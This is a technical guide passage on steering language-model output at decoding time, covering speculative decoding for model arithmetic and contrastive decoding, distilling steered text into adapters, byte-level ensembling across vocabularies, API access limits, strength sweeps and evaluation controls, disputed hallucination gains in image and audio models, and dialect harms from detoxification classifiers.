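The output has exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced alone. Suppose the draft distribution gives tokens A, B and C in the toy vocabulary probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the target distribution, which adds 1.5 to C's logit, gives them 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. Step 3 keeps a drafted A or B 76% of the time and always keeps a drafted C. The total probability of a rejection is 0.217, and the replacement is always C, because only C is more probable under the target than under the draft. C therefore ends up with its target probability,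 0.090 + 0.217 = 0.307.

### Delaying the terms of a formula

Dekoninck and colleagues extend this to model arithmetic, where part of a formula can draft tokens for the whole. For M + 0.5M_formal, the unprompted model M generates a few tokens. The model with the formal prompt then processes them in a single pass, and the software accepts or rejects each token according to the full formula. With more terms, each partial formula drafts for the next longer one, and Dekoninck and colleagues prove that the final tokens follow the full formula's distribution. The software uses a calibration run of ten samples to set how many tokens to draft before it evaluates each term.

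Union terms can be delayed in the same way, but classifier terms have to run at every token, presumably because a classifier has to score each candidate separately and delaying it would save nothing.

They timed this on Llama 2 13B Chat. M itself also had a draft model, a table that predicts each token from the one before it.

| Formula | Calls per token, ordinary | Calls, speculative | Time per token, ordinary | Time, speculative |
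|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.00 | 0.80 | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms |
| M + 0.5M_formal | 2.00 | 1.03 | 48.4 ms | 30.4 ms |
| M + 0.5M_angry | 2.00 | 1.12 | 49.3 ms | 33.0 ms |
| M + 0.2M_formal + 0.5M_happy + 0.05M_sports | 4.00 | 1.32 | 97.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| M + M_formal + 0.1M_angry + 0.4M_sports | 4.00 | 1.44 | 97.0 ms | 46.1 ms |

For the last formula, the number of calls fell by a factor of 2.8 but the time by only 2.1, probably because each call handles more tokens and the checking also takes time. The resulting 46.1 ms is still twice the 22.8 ms that the single model needs with the same table, so the paper's description of the remaining overhead as marginal is generous.

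Drafting saves less when steering is stronger, because the draft and target distributions overlap less. The chance of keeping a drafted token is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the smaller of each token's draft and target probabilities. In the toy example, this is 0.78 with an offset of 1.5 and 0.42 with an offset of 3. If the chance is the same at every position, drafting four tokens at a time yields 3.3 tokens per check on average in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Dekoninck and colleagues found the same trend for M + λM_a, where calls per token rose as λ increased from 0.1 to 1.0.

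All the formulas they timed have positive weights. A formula like 2M_formal − M moves further from M, which should reduce the saving.

### Using the amateur as the draft model

Contrastive decoding already runs a small amateur model beside a large expert model, so the amateur can also draft tokens for speculative decoding. In *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) have the amateur draft four tokens, which the expert processes in one pass. The method then accepts or rejects each token according to the contrast distribution instead of the expert's own. Drafting already produces the amateur's logits for these four tokens, so the contrast requires an extra amateur pass only when all four are accepted, because the contrast for the bonus fifth token also needs the amateur's logits.

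If a is the chance of accepting a guess, c is the time of an amateur pass divided by that of an expert pass, and the amateur drafts n tokens, the expected speed-up over the expert alone is

(1 − a^(n+1)) / [(1 − a)(1 + cn + ca^n)]

With Llama 2 models of 7B and 70B, Yuan and colleagues report a 3.32-fold speed-up on GSM8K school maths. They calculated this from the measured acceptance rate and an assumed c of 0.05 rather than timing it. The figure implies that about 90% of guesses passed, which is high partly because they had fine-tuned both models on the same maths problems. The 7B model has a tenth of the 70B model's parameters, so a c of 0.1 may be more realistic, which would reduce the speed-up to 2.8.

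The text quality matched that of ordinary contrastive decoding, as the method guarantees. The contrast itself raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 64.2% to 64.9%, but it raised the score on HumanEval's programming problems from about 29% to 37%.

Using the amateur to draft tokens partly conflicts with the contrast, which penalizes the tokens that the amateur favours too much, the same ones it is likely to draft. Yuan and colleagues found that the acceptance rate depended heavily on the settings, especially for the original contrast score.

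### Paying for steering once, in training

If you always want the same steering, you can generate steered text in advance and train a model on it. The trained model then writes steered text in a single pass.

In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) did this for PPLM. They used PPLM to steer replies from DialoGPT, a chat version of GPT-2, toward six attributes, such as a negative tone or the topic of sport. For each prompt they generated ten replies and kept the one the attribute classifier rated best. For each attribute they then trained an adapter, a set of small layers inserted into the frozen model that adds less than 1.5% to its parameters.

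The adapters did better than PPLM, which had produced their training data. A separate classifier found the right attribute in 70% of the adapters' replies, against 50% for PPLM, and their perplexity was 41.6, against 45.9. Human judges also thought the adapters' replies showed the attribute more clearly. However, the adapters' replies were less varied and often repeated a few words, such as "horrible" and "terrible".

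Madotto and colleagues report 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for the adapters, a ratio of about 1,200. Something about the setup probably inflated this ratio, because it is far above the 52-fold slowdown that Krause and colleagues measured against unsteered generation. The adapters would be much faster with either figure.

Steered text from a small model can also train a larger one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) starts with a 3B model and a preference-tuned version of it, and amplifies the difference between them to write better answers than the tuned model would write alone. A 7B or 8B model then learns from these answers in two stages. It first imitates them, and then learns to prefer them to its own. The figures are averages of four win rates on two tests of instruction following:

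| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating ordinary answers from the tuned 3B model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitating contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitating contrastive answers, then preferring them | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison, because both use imitation and differ in how the small model wrote the answers. The contrast added 12 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. Scores on seven general benchmarks, including school maths, changed by less than a point after both stages. The best contrast settings were equivalent to λ between about 1 and 2.3.

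A written answer records only which token the steered model chose. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OGLS-SD*, train on the steered probabilities of the whole vocabulary instead. The model attempts each maths problem eight times, and a checker sorts the attempts into right and wrong. For every token of a wrong attempt, the target logits are

z_target = z + λ(z_right − z_wrong)

Here z are the logits with only the problem in the prompt, z_right are the average logits when the prompt also contains a correct solution, and z_wrong are the average logits when it contains an incorrect one. The strength λ rises to 3 during training. The model learns to match the softmax of these targets over the first 1,024 tokens of the attempt. It also trains on the endings of short correct attempts, which stops its answers from growing too long.

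Training with the contrast raised the average score of Qwen3 1.7B across five sets of maths problems from 58.1 to 64.8, compared with 62.1 when the targets came from a prompt with one reference solution and no contrast. For the 4B model, the scores were 74.9 before training, 78.3 with the contrast and 76.3 without it. Subtracting the incorrect solutions seems to matter, since the smaller model scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME competition with the full method but 55.4% when Yang and colleagues amplified the effect of correct solutions without subtracting incorrect ones.

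Unlike steering, training doesn't let you adjust the strength for each request, and each new attribute needs a new training run. If you train an adapter, you can still restore the original model by removing it.

### Models with different vocabularies

Adding the logits of two models only makes sense if each position refers to the same token in both vocabularies. Token number 509 may be "ld" in one vocabulary and something unrelated in another. Matching tokens by spelling doesn't fully solve this, because one model may have a single token for a word that the other splits in two.

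Prompt contrasts and layer contrasts avoid mismatched vocabularies by using one model. A classifier that reads plain text avoids them too, since you can turn each candidate token into text first. Contrastive decoding and tuning differences usually rely on models from one family, but some families pad the output layer to different lengths for different model sizes, so you have to cut off the unused entries before adding the logits.

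A suitable second model may not exist. Comma 7B, the best openly licensed model available to He, Hayase and colleagues, had its own tokenizer, so they trained their 1.8B safe model from scratch on 169.5 billion tokens, using Llama's vocabulary.

The alternative is to combine the models one byte at a time. A byte takes one of 256 values, and an English letter is one byte, so every model can share this vocabulary. Suppose a model's next token is "cat" with probability 0.4, "car" with probability 0.3 and "dog" with probability 0.3. The next byte is then "c" with probability 0.7 and "d" with probability 0.3. After "ca", it is "t" with probability 0.57 and "r" with probability 0.43. A second model that splits "cat" into "ca" and "t" gives probabilities for the same bytes, so you can combine the two with any of the usual formulas.

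You can't get these probabilities by giving the model the unfinished word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Hello wor". A 1B OLMo 2 model gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because "world" was always a single token in training, so "ld" never followed "wor". After "Hello" alone, the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03.

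ByteSampler keeps a tree of every valid way to split the text so far into tokens, where the last token may extend beyond the end of the text. It finds the probability of each possible next byte by adding up the probabilities of the splits in which that byte comes next. The tree stays small because only the last few bytes are ambiguous. For a 100-character text, ByteSampler needs an average of 24.2 token evaluations, compared with 23.5 for ordinary processing. It works with tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, the most common kind.

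Hayase and colleagues used it to add the tuning difference of a 1B OLMo 2 model to an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different vocabulary:

| Test | Llama alone | Small tuned model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On maths and knowledge, the combination did far better than either model alone. Llama's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the right format, and the small model corrected this. On instructions, the combination scored no higher than the small model alone.

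Averaging the byte probabilities of three small models from different families beat the best single model on five of seven tasks, though by less than a point on two of them.

Byte-level decoding is slower mainly because it takes more steps, since an English token is about four bytes long. He, Hayase and colleagues found that a byte-level version of Anchored Decoding took 1.2 times as long as the 70B model, or 1.5 times as long with the deduction for risky prompts. The 70B baseline seems to have generated bytes as well, in which case these ratios leave out the time added by switching from tokens to bytes. Computing the deduction also delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

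In return, the byte-level version could use a larger safe model, Comma 7B. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, its best fluency score was 4.23, compared with 4.02 for the token-level version with the smaller safe model. Factual accuracy was about the same.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* also mentions converting one model's distribution into a distribution over the other's tokens. Generation still produces whole tokens, but the converted model needs extra passes wherever one token of the target vocabulary corresponds to several of its own. Hayase and colleagues warn that several earlier ways of combining mismatched vocabularies may distort the output distribution.

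### What each level of access allows

| What you can use | Methods that become possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Prompting, or generating several answers and choosing the best |
| Fixed token biases | Word lists with a constant bonus or penalty |
| Log-probabilities of the top tokens | Classifier reweighting, prompt contrasts and tuning differences, limited to those tokens |
| All the logits at every step | Any method that adds logit offsets |
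| Weights and activations | Gradient steering, focus vectors, changes to attention and layer contrasts |

Commercial interfaces mostly fall in the first three rows. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and accepted biases from −100 to 100 on chosen tokens, but its reasoning models generally supported neither. Google's Gemini interface returned log-probabilities for some models but had no setting for token biases. Anthropic's interface for Claude offered neither. These options vary between models and can change with a new release, so it is worth checking the documentation for the exact model.

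A token bias stays the same for the whole response, so it has the weaknesses of any fixed word list. To apply offsets that depend on the context, you have to request one token at a time, adjust the returned log-probabilities, pick a token yourself and send the longer text back. This works only if the interface can continue a partly written answer. Because the prompt is resent for every token, the model processes about 120,000 tokens in total for a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer, and a prompt contrast doubles this. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but that doesn't reduce the delay from making 200 separate requests.

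Short lists of log-probabilities also cause a problem for contrasts. If a token is in the top 20 with one prompt but not with the other, you know only that its probability with the other prompt is below the lowest one listed there. The true contrast could be much larger than the one you calculate.

Open-weight models make the last two rows of the table possible. Hugging Face's *Transformers* library accepts a logits processor, a function that receives the logits at each step and returns changed ones. *vLLM*, a library for serving many users quickly, supports token biases and custom logits processors. In both, a processor for a word list takes only a few lines of code. Contrasting two models or prompts takes more work, because the processor has to run the second one itself and keep a separate cache for it.

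Custom steering can also conflict with features that make these libraries fast. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* lists poor compatibility with common acceleration techniques as a limitation of contrastive decoding, though its own method uses the contrast only to prepare training data. For model arithmetic formulas, Dekoninck and colleagues' library handles the separate caches and speculative sampling, so starting with it is easier than writing a processor.

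## Setting the strength and testing whether steering worked

A steering strength that works in one setup rarely works in another. Papers define strength on different scales (the sections on prompt contrasts and model arithmetic give conversions), and two models can respond very differently to the same offset. You usually have to try several strengths and measure how each one changes the text.

### Running a sweep

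1. Collect at least 50 prompts like the ones you will use in practice, and put a third of them aside for the final test.
2. Fix the sampling settings and the maximum length.
3. Generate text from the remaining prompts without steering, then at six to ten strengths, each about 1.5 to 2 times the one before.
4. Score every text for the attribute, for fluency and for relevance to the prompt. At each strength, also measure accuracy on an unrelated task, such as school maths.
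5. Plot the attribute against fluency and against accuracy, with one point per strength.
6. Pick a strength by a rule you wrote down beforehand, such as the highest attribute score that costs no more than two points of accuracy.
7. Run that strength on the prompts you put aside, next to a plain prompt and a simple control.

The separate prompts matter because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate the true value. If 14 strengths were equally good and each average had an independent standard error of two points, the highest average would be about 3.4 points too high.

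If you have few prompts, you can use cross-validation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tries 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100 on 16 prompts, split into five groups. It picks the best strength on four groups, scores that strength on the fifth, and repeats this for each group, so every prompt is used for testing at a strength chosen without it.

The rule in step 6 can also combine the scores. The same paper uses the harmonic mean of the attribute and fluency scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A text that scores 1 for the attribute and 0 for fluency gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) instead discards any setting with a fluency score below 1 out of 2. It instructs the judge model to ignore relevance, so a fluent reply about the wrong subject passes.

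Relevance therefore needs its own score. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering through activations. Topical relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 for the baselines.

Accuracy can also fall because steering breaks the answer format. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports accuracy on 200 science questions twice, once over all answers and once over those in a valid format. Suppose steering lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, but a quarter of the answers have an invalid format and 80% of the rest are right. Accuracy on the valid answers is then the same as before steering, so the problem to fix is the format.

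### What to compare with

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had people rate continuations from 1 to 10. On an instruction-tuned Mistral model, prompting for non-toxic text scored 7.86, compared with 7.35 for FUDGE. Prompting for a positive tone scored 8.11, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE. The margins of error were about half a point, so each gap is modest, but prompting beat the steering methods on most tasks.

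The other comparison is with a control that changes the output about as much as steering does but lacks the information that is supposed to make steering work. *Steering the Language Axis* matches two kinds of steering by the size of the change they make, not by their raw strengths. For logit methods, you can match the average per-token KL divergence from the base model.

| What you are testing | Control |
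|---|---|
| A word list | The same bonus on random tokens from the same candidates |
| A contrast with a document or instruction | The same contrast with an unrelated text of similar length |
| A contrast with a plausibility mask | The mask alone, and greedy decoding |
| Yes-or-no answers | One constant added to the logit of "Yes" on every question |

### Choosing the scorers

The classifier that steers the text shouldn't also grade it, and a second classifier helps only if it was trained on different data. Either one can also be unreliable on text unlike its training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may misjudge chat replies. Ashok and Póczos suggest generating text from your own prompts with the model you want to steer, having a capable language model label it, and training the classifier on the labeled text.

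A single accuracy figure can hide a failure to steer. In the toxicity test of An and colleagues, prompting got 50.25% accuracy but only 0.5% recall, which means the model almost never produced toxic text when the test called for it. Reporting results separately for each class would make this failure clear.

Human ratings also need careful design. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raters first see the response alone and score its fluency, then see the instruction, and finally learn the concept. They can't return to earlier steps, so knowing the concept doesn't affect their fluency score. The study also leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks, because successful steering toward them looks the same as broken text.

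In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters each compared 200 pairs of texts to check a judge model's scores. The raters were the paper's own authors, so outside raters would have made a stronger check. With 200 independent comparisons, a method needs to win about 57% of them before you can rule out an even split.

### Disputed gains in image models

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding, a popular remedy, runs the model on the image and on a noisy copy, then applies the prompt-contrast formula. Without a clear image, the model should rely on guesses about what such scenes usually contain, so subtracting the noisy run's logits should remove those guesses.

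Much of the evidence comes from POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in the image. "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that the gains on this test have nothing to do with hallucination. They first looked at how often LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" on two sets of questions, using greedy decoding:

| Run | COCO random: accuracy | COCO random: "Yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: "Yes" |
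|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Contrast of the two | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The noisy image makes the model say "No" more often, so subtracting that run pushes answers toward "Yes". This helps when the model says "Yes" too rarely and hurts when it already says it too often. Two crude controls had much the same effect. On the COCO questions, adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6%, and changing close decisions to "Yes" gave 89.6%, better than the contrast. (*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also reports a bias in how often such models say "Yes".)

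Their second argument is about the plausibility mask. Many papers compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling, which does worse than greedy decoding on yes-or-no questions. In one example, the model assigns 91.2% probability to the correct answer, "No", and 8.8% to "Yes", so sampling picks the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. A mask with a cutoff of 0.1 removes "Yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers correctly.

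Averaged over three models and three sets of GQA questions, the contrast and its mask together added 2.0 points over sampling, and the mask alone added 1.4. The mask therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of it.

### Looking at every layer

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the correction inside the network. They applied LLaVA's output layer to the vectors at each depth, as DoLa does, and measured how much the contrast shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" on 9,000 POPE questions.

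A useful correction would lower false "Yes" answers and leave true ones alone. At the output, the noisy-image contrast pushed 96.5% of the false ones further toward "Yes". In random pairs of one false and one true "Yes", the false one got the smaller push 52.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An artificial shift built to target hallucinations scored about 89% on the same test, so the test could have detected a real correction.

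From layer 8 onward, the model's activations contained enough information for a simple classifier to tell whether the object was in the image. But the noisy run also contains much of this information, so the subtraction cancels it.

Adding a constant 0.84 to the logit of "Yes" on every question gave higher accuracy (86.9%) than greedy decoding (85.5%) or the best of three contrastive methods (85.9%). Bendre and colleagues chose that constant on the test questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy. However, replacing the noisy-image contrast's shifts with their average, which needs no tuning, also raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%.

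They also tested captions, and the table gives the percentage that mention at least one object not in the image. Self-introspective decoding subtracts the logits from a run that keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noisy-image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
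| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best throughout. On LLaVA, replacing the noisy-image contrast with random noise of similar size lowered the figure from 57.2 to 51.4.

The paper's claim that the shift is unrelated to hallucination at every layer is too strong for two of the three methods. Self-introspective decoding gave the false "Yes" the smaller push 69% of the time, and a contrast with a misleading instruction did so 64% of the time. Neither effect was big enough to correct many answers. The layer analysis also covers only one fairly old model. Still, the two papers together make a good case that these methods mostly move a threshold. *HTDC* (2026) still describes contrastive decoding as one of the most widely used remedies that need no training.

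### Larger gains in one audio model

The results for audio are more favourable. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four contrastive methods with greedy decoding, so a switch from sampling to near-greedy decoding can't explain the gains. The method with the largest gains subtracts the logits from a run without the audio. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on SAKURA, a test of recognizing sounds and voices, from 69.6% to 82.7%, and its score on a harder reasoning test from 45.1% to 54.3%. Two other models benefited little. DeSTA2.5-Audio rose from 75.0% to 76.1% on SAKURA, and Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 75.0% to 73.9% on another test.

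To find out why, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. On Qwen's answers, it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For Qwen, the contrast corrected 41% of errors in which the model claimed there was no audio and 34% in which it guessed or refused. It corrected only 23% of errors with stated reasoning and 19% of flat wrong assertions. The other two models made almost none of the first two kinds of error.

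Subtracting the run without audio seems to help by discouraging openings such as "Hmm" or "Sorry", which the model tends to produce when it has no audio. Among the cases where Qwen wrongly claimed there was no audio, the contrast fixed 56% of the errors where it changed the first token and 10.5% of those where it didn't.

Qwen answered many more questions correctly, which is evidence against the idea that contrastive gains are always an illusion. But the result also fits a one-sided shift, here from refusing to answering, and some forced answers on a multiple-choice test will be right by luck. The study doesn't test a fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry", or a prompt saying that the audio is attached, either of which would show how much of the gain depends on the contrast.

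Steering can break right answers as well as fix wrong ones, so both need to be counted. On Audio Flamingo 3, the two best methods fixed on average 17.6% of the model's most common errors and broke 6.2% of its right answers. At these rates, a model that starts at 75% accuracy would gain about 4.4 points and lose about 4.7. Lin and colleagues recommend checking which errors a model makes before adding a second run at every token.

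### Preference and usefulness

A sweep usually shows the attribute getting stronger while the text gets worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the two effects on one scale. For each request, they take two matching answers, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review, with probabilities P₊ and P₋ under the steered model:

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

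Preference measures which of the two reviews the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to write either one.

They tested fine-tuned weights, small add-on weight matrices and steering vectors on two models. In all three cases, preference rose linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Their explanation is that strong steering moves the activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, but they have several adjustable parameters, so the close fit is only weak support for the explanation. The utility measure is also narrow, because a well-written review counts against utility if its wording differs from the two samples.

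The analysis doesn't cover logit methods. You can compute the same quantities for them, though, and they needn't follow the same curve. Suppose a prompt contrast has to choose between "wonderful", "terrible" and a nonsense token. Their logits are 2, 2 and −8, and each unit of strength λ adds 1, −1 and 4:

| λ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, log-odds | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of a real word | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

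By the odds rule, preference for a single token keeps rising in a straight line as λ grows. Usefulness hardly changes at first, then collapses between λ = 2 and λ = 4. A sweep with widely spaced strengths could miss the start of the collapse, so it helps to test a few more strengths around the one you plan to use. A plausibility mask would remove the nonsense token here, but it can't prevent every loss of usefulness. For example, the text could still drift off topic.

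### Harm to minority dialects

Average scores can also hide damage to particular groups of users. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten samples. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, which is closer to the mainstream standard, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

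The gap grew with steering strength. GPT-2's perplexity on tweets in African-American English was about three times its perplexity on matching tweets in White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times at the strongest GeDi setting. Perplexity exaggerates the difference, since a few nearly banned tokens can dominate the average, but human raters saw the same pattern. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were consistently worse for prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic.

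The likely cause is the training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention the groups they attack. A classifier trained on these labels steers the language model away from the dialect and from words for those groups.

Later work supports this explanation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, the toxicity scorer used in many detoxification results. They cite evidence that it flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, while missing hate against marginalized groups. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. This evidence concerns classifiers, not steered output from current models, so the size of the harm today is uncertain. If your users write in several dialects or languages,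 it makes sense to run the sweep separately for each.

### Perspective is closing

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but the service ends on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Comparing Perspective scores from different years was already risky, because Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. Small differences between the toxicity scores that different papers report therefore mean little. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the original tests.

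For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open-weight classifier with a fixed version reported alongside them. They also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a reference for old results. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it isn't an independent check on a steering model trained on the same comments.

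### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rare nonsense tokens | A huge ratio between two tiny probabilities | Add a plausibility mask or lower the strength |
| Repetition | A fixed bonus on the same words, gradient steps that are too large, or greedy decoding | Lower the strength, steer only the first 20 or so tokens, or switch to sampling |
| No effect | The two runs barely differ, the sampler removes the favoured tokens first, or the setting means "no steering" on that paper's scale | Rank the vocabulary by the difference in logits, rewrite the prompt, and check the order of steps and the scale |
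| Sudden jumps | Odds grow exponentially with strength, or the weights in a formula sum to nearly zero | Test smaller steps around the jump, and write extra terms as differences |
| Lost accuracy | The contrast overrides right answers, the amateur is too strong, or the format breaks | Count fixed and broken answers, use a weaker amateur, and score the format separately |
| Good scores with poor text | The text exploits the scorer, or repetition lowers perplexity | Read samples, score with an unrelated classifier, and add human ratings |
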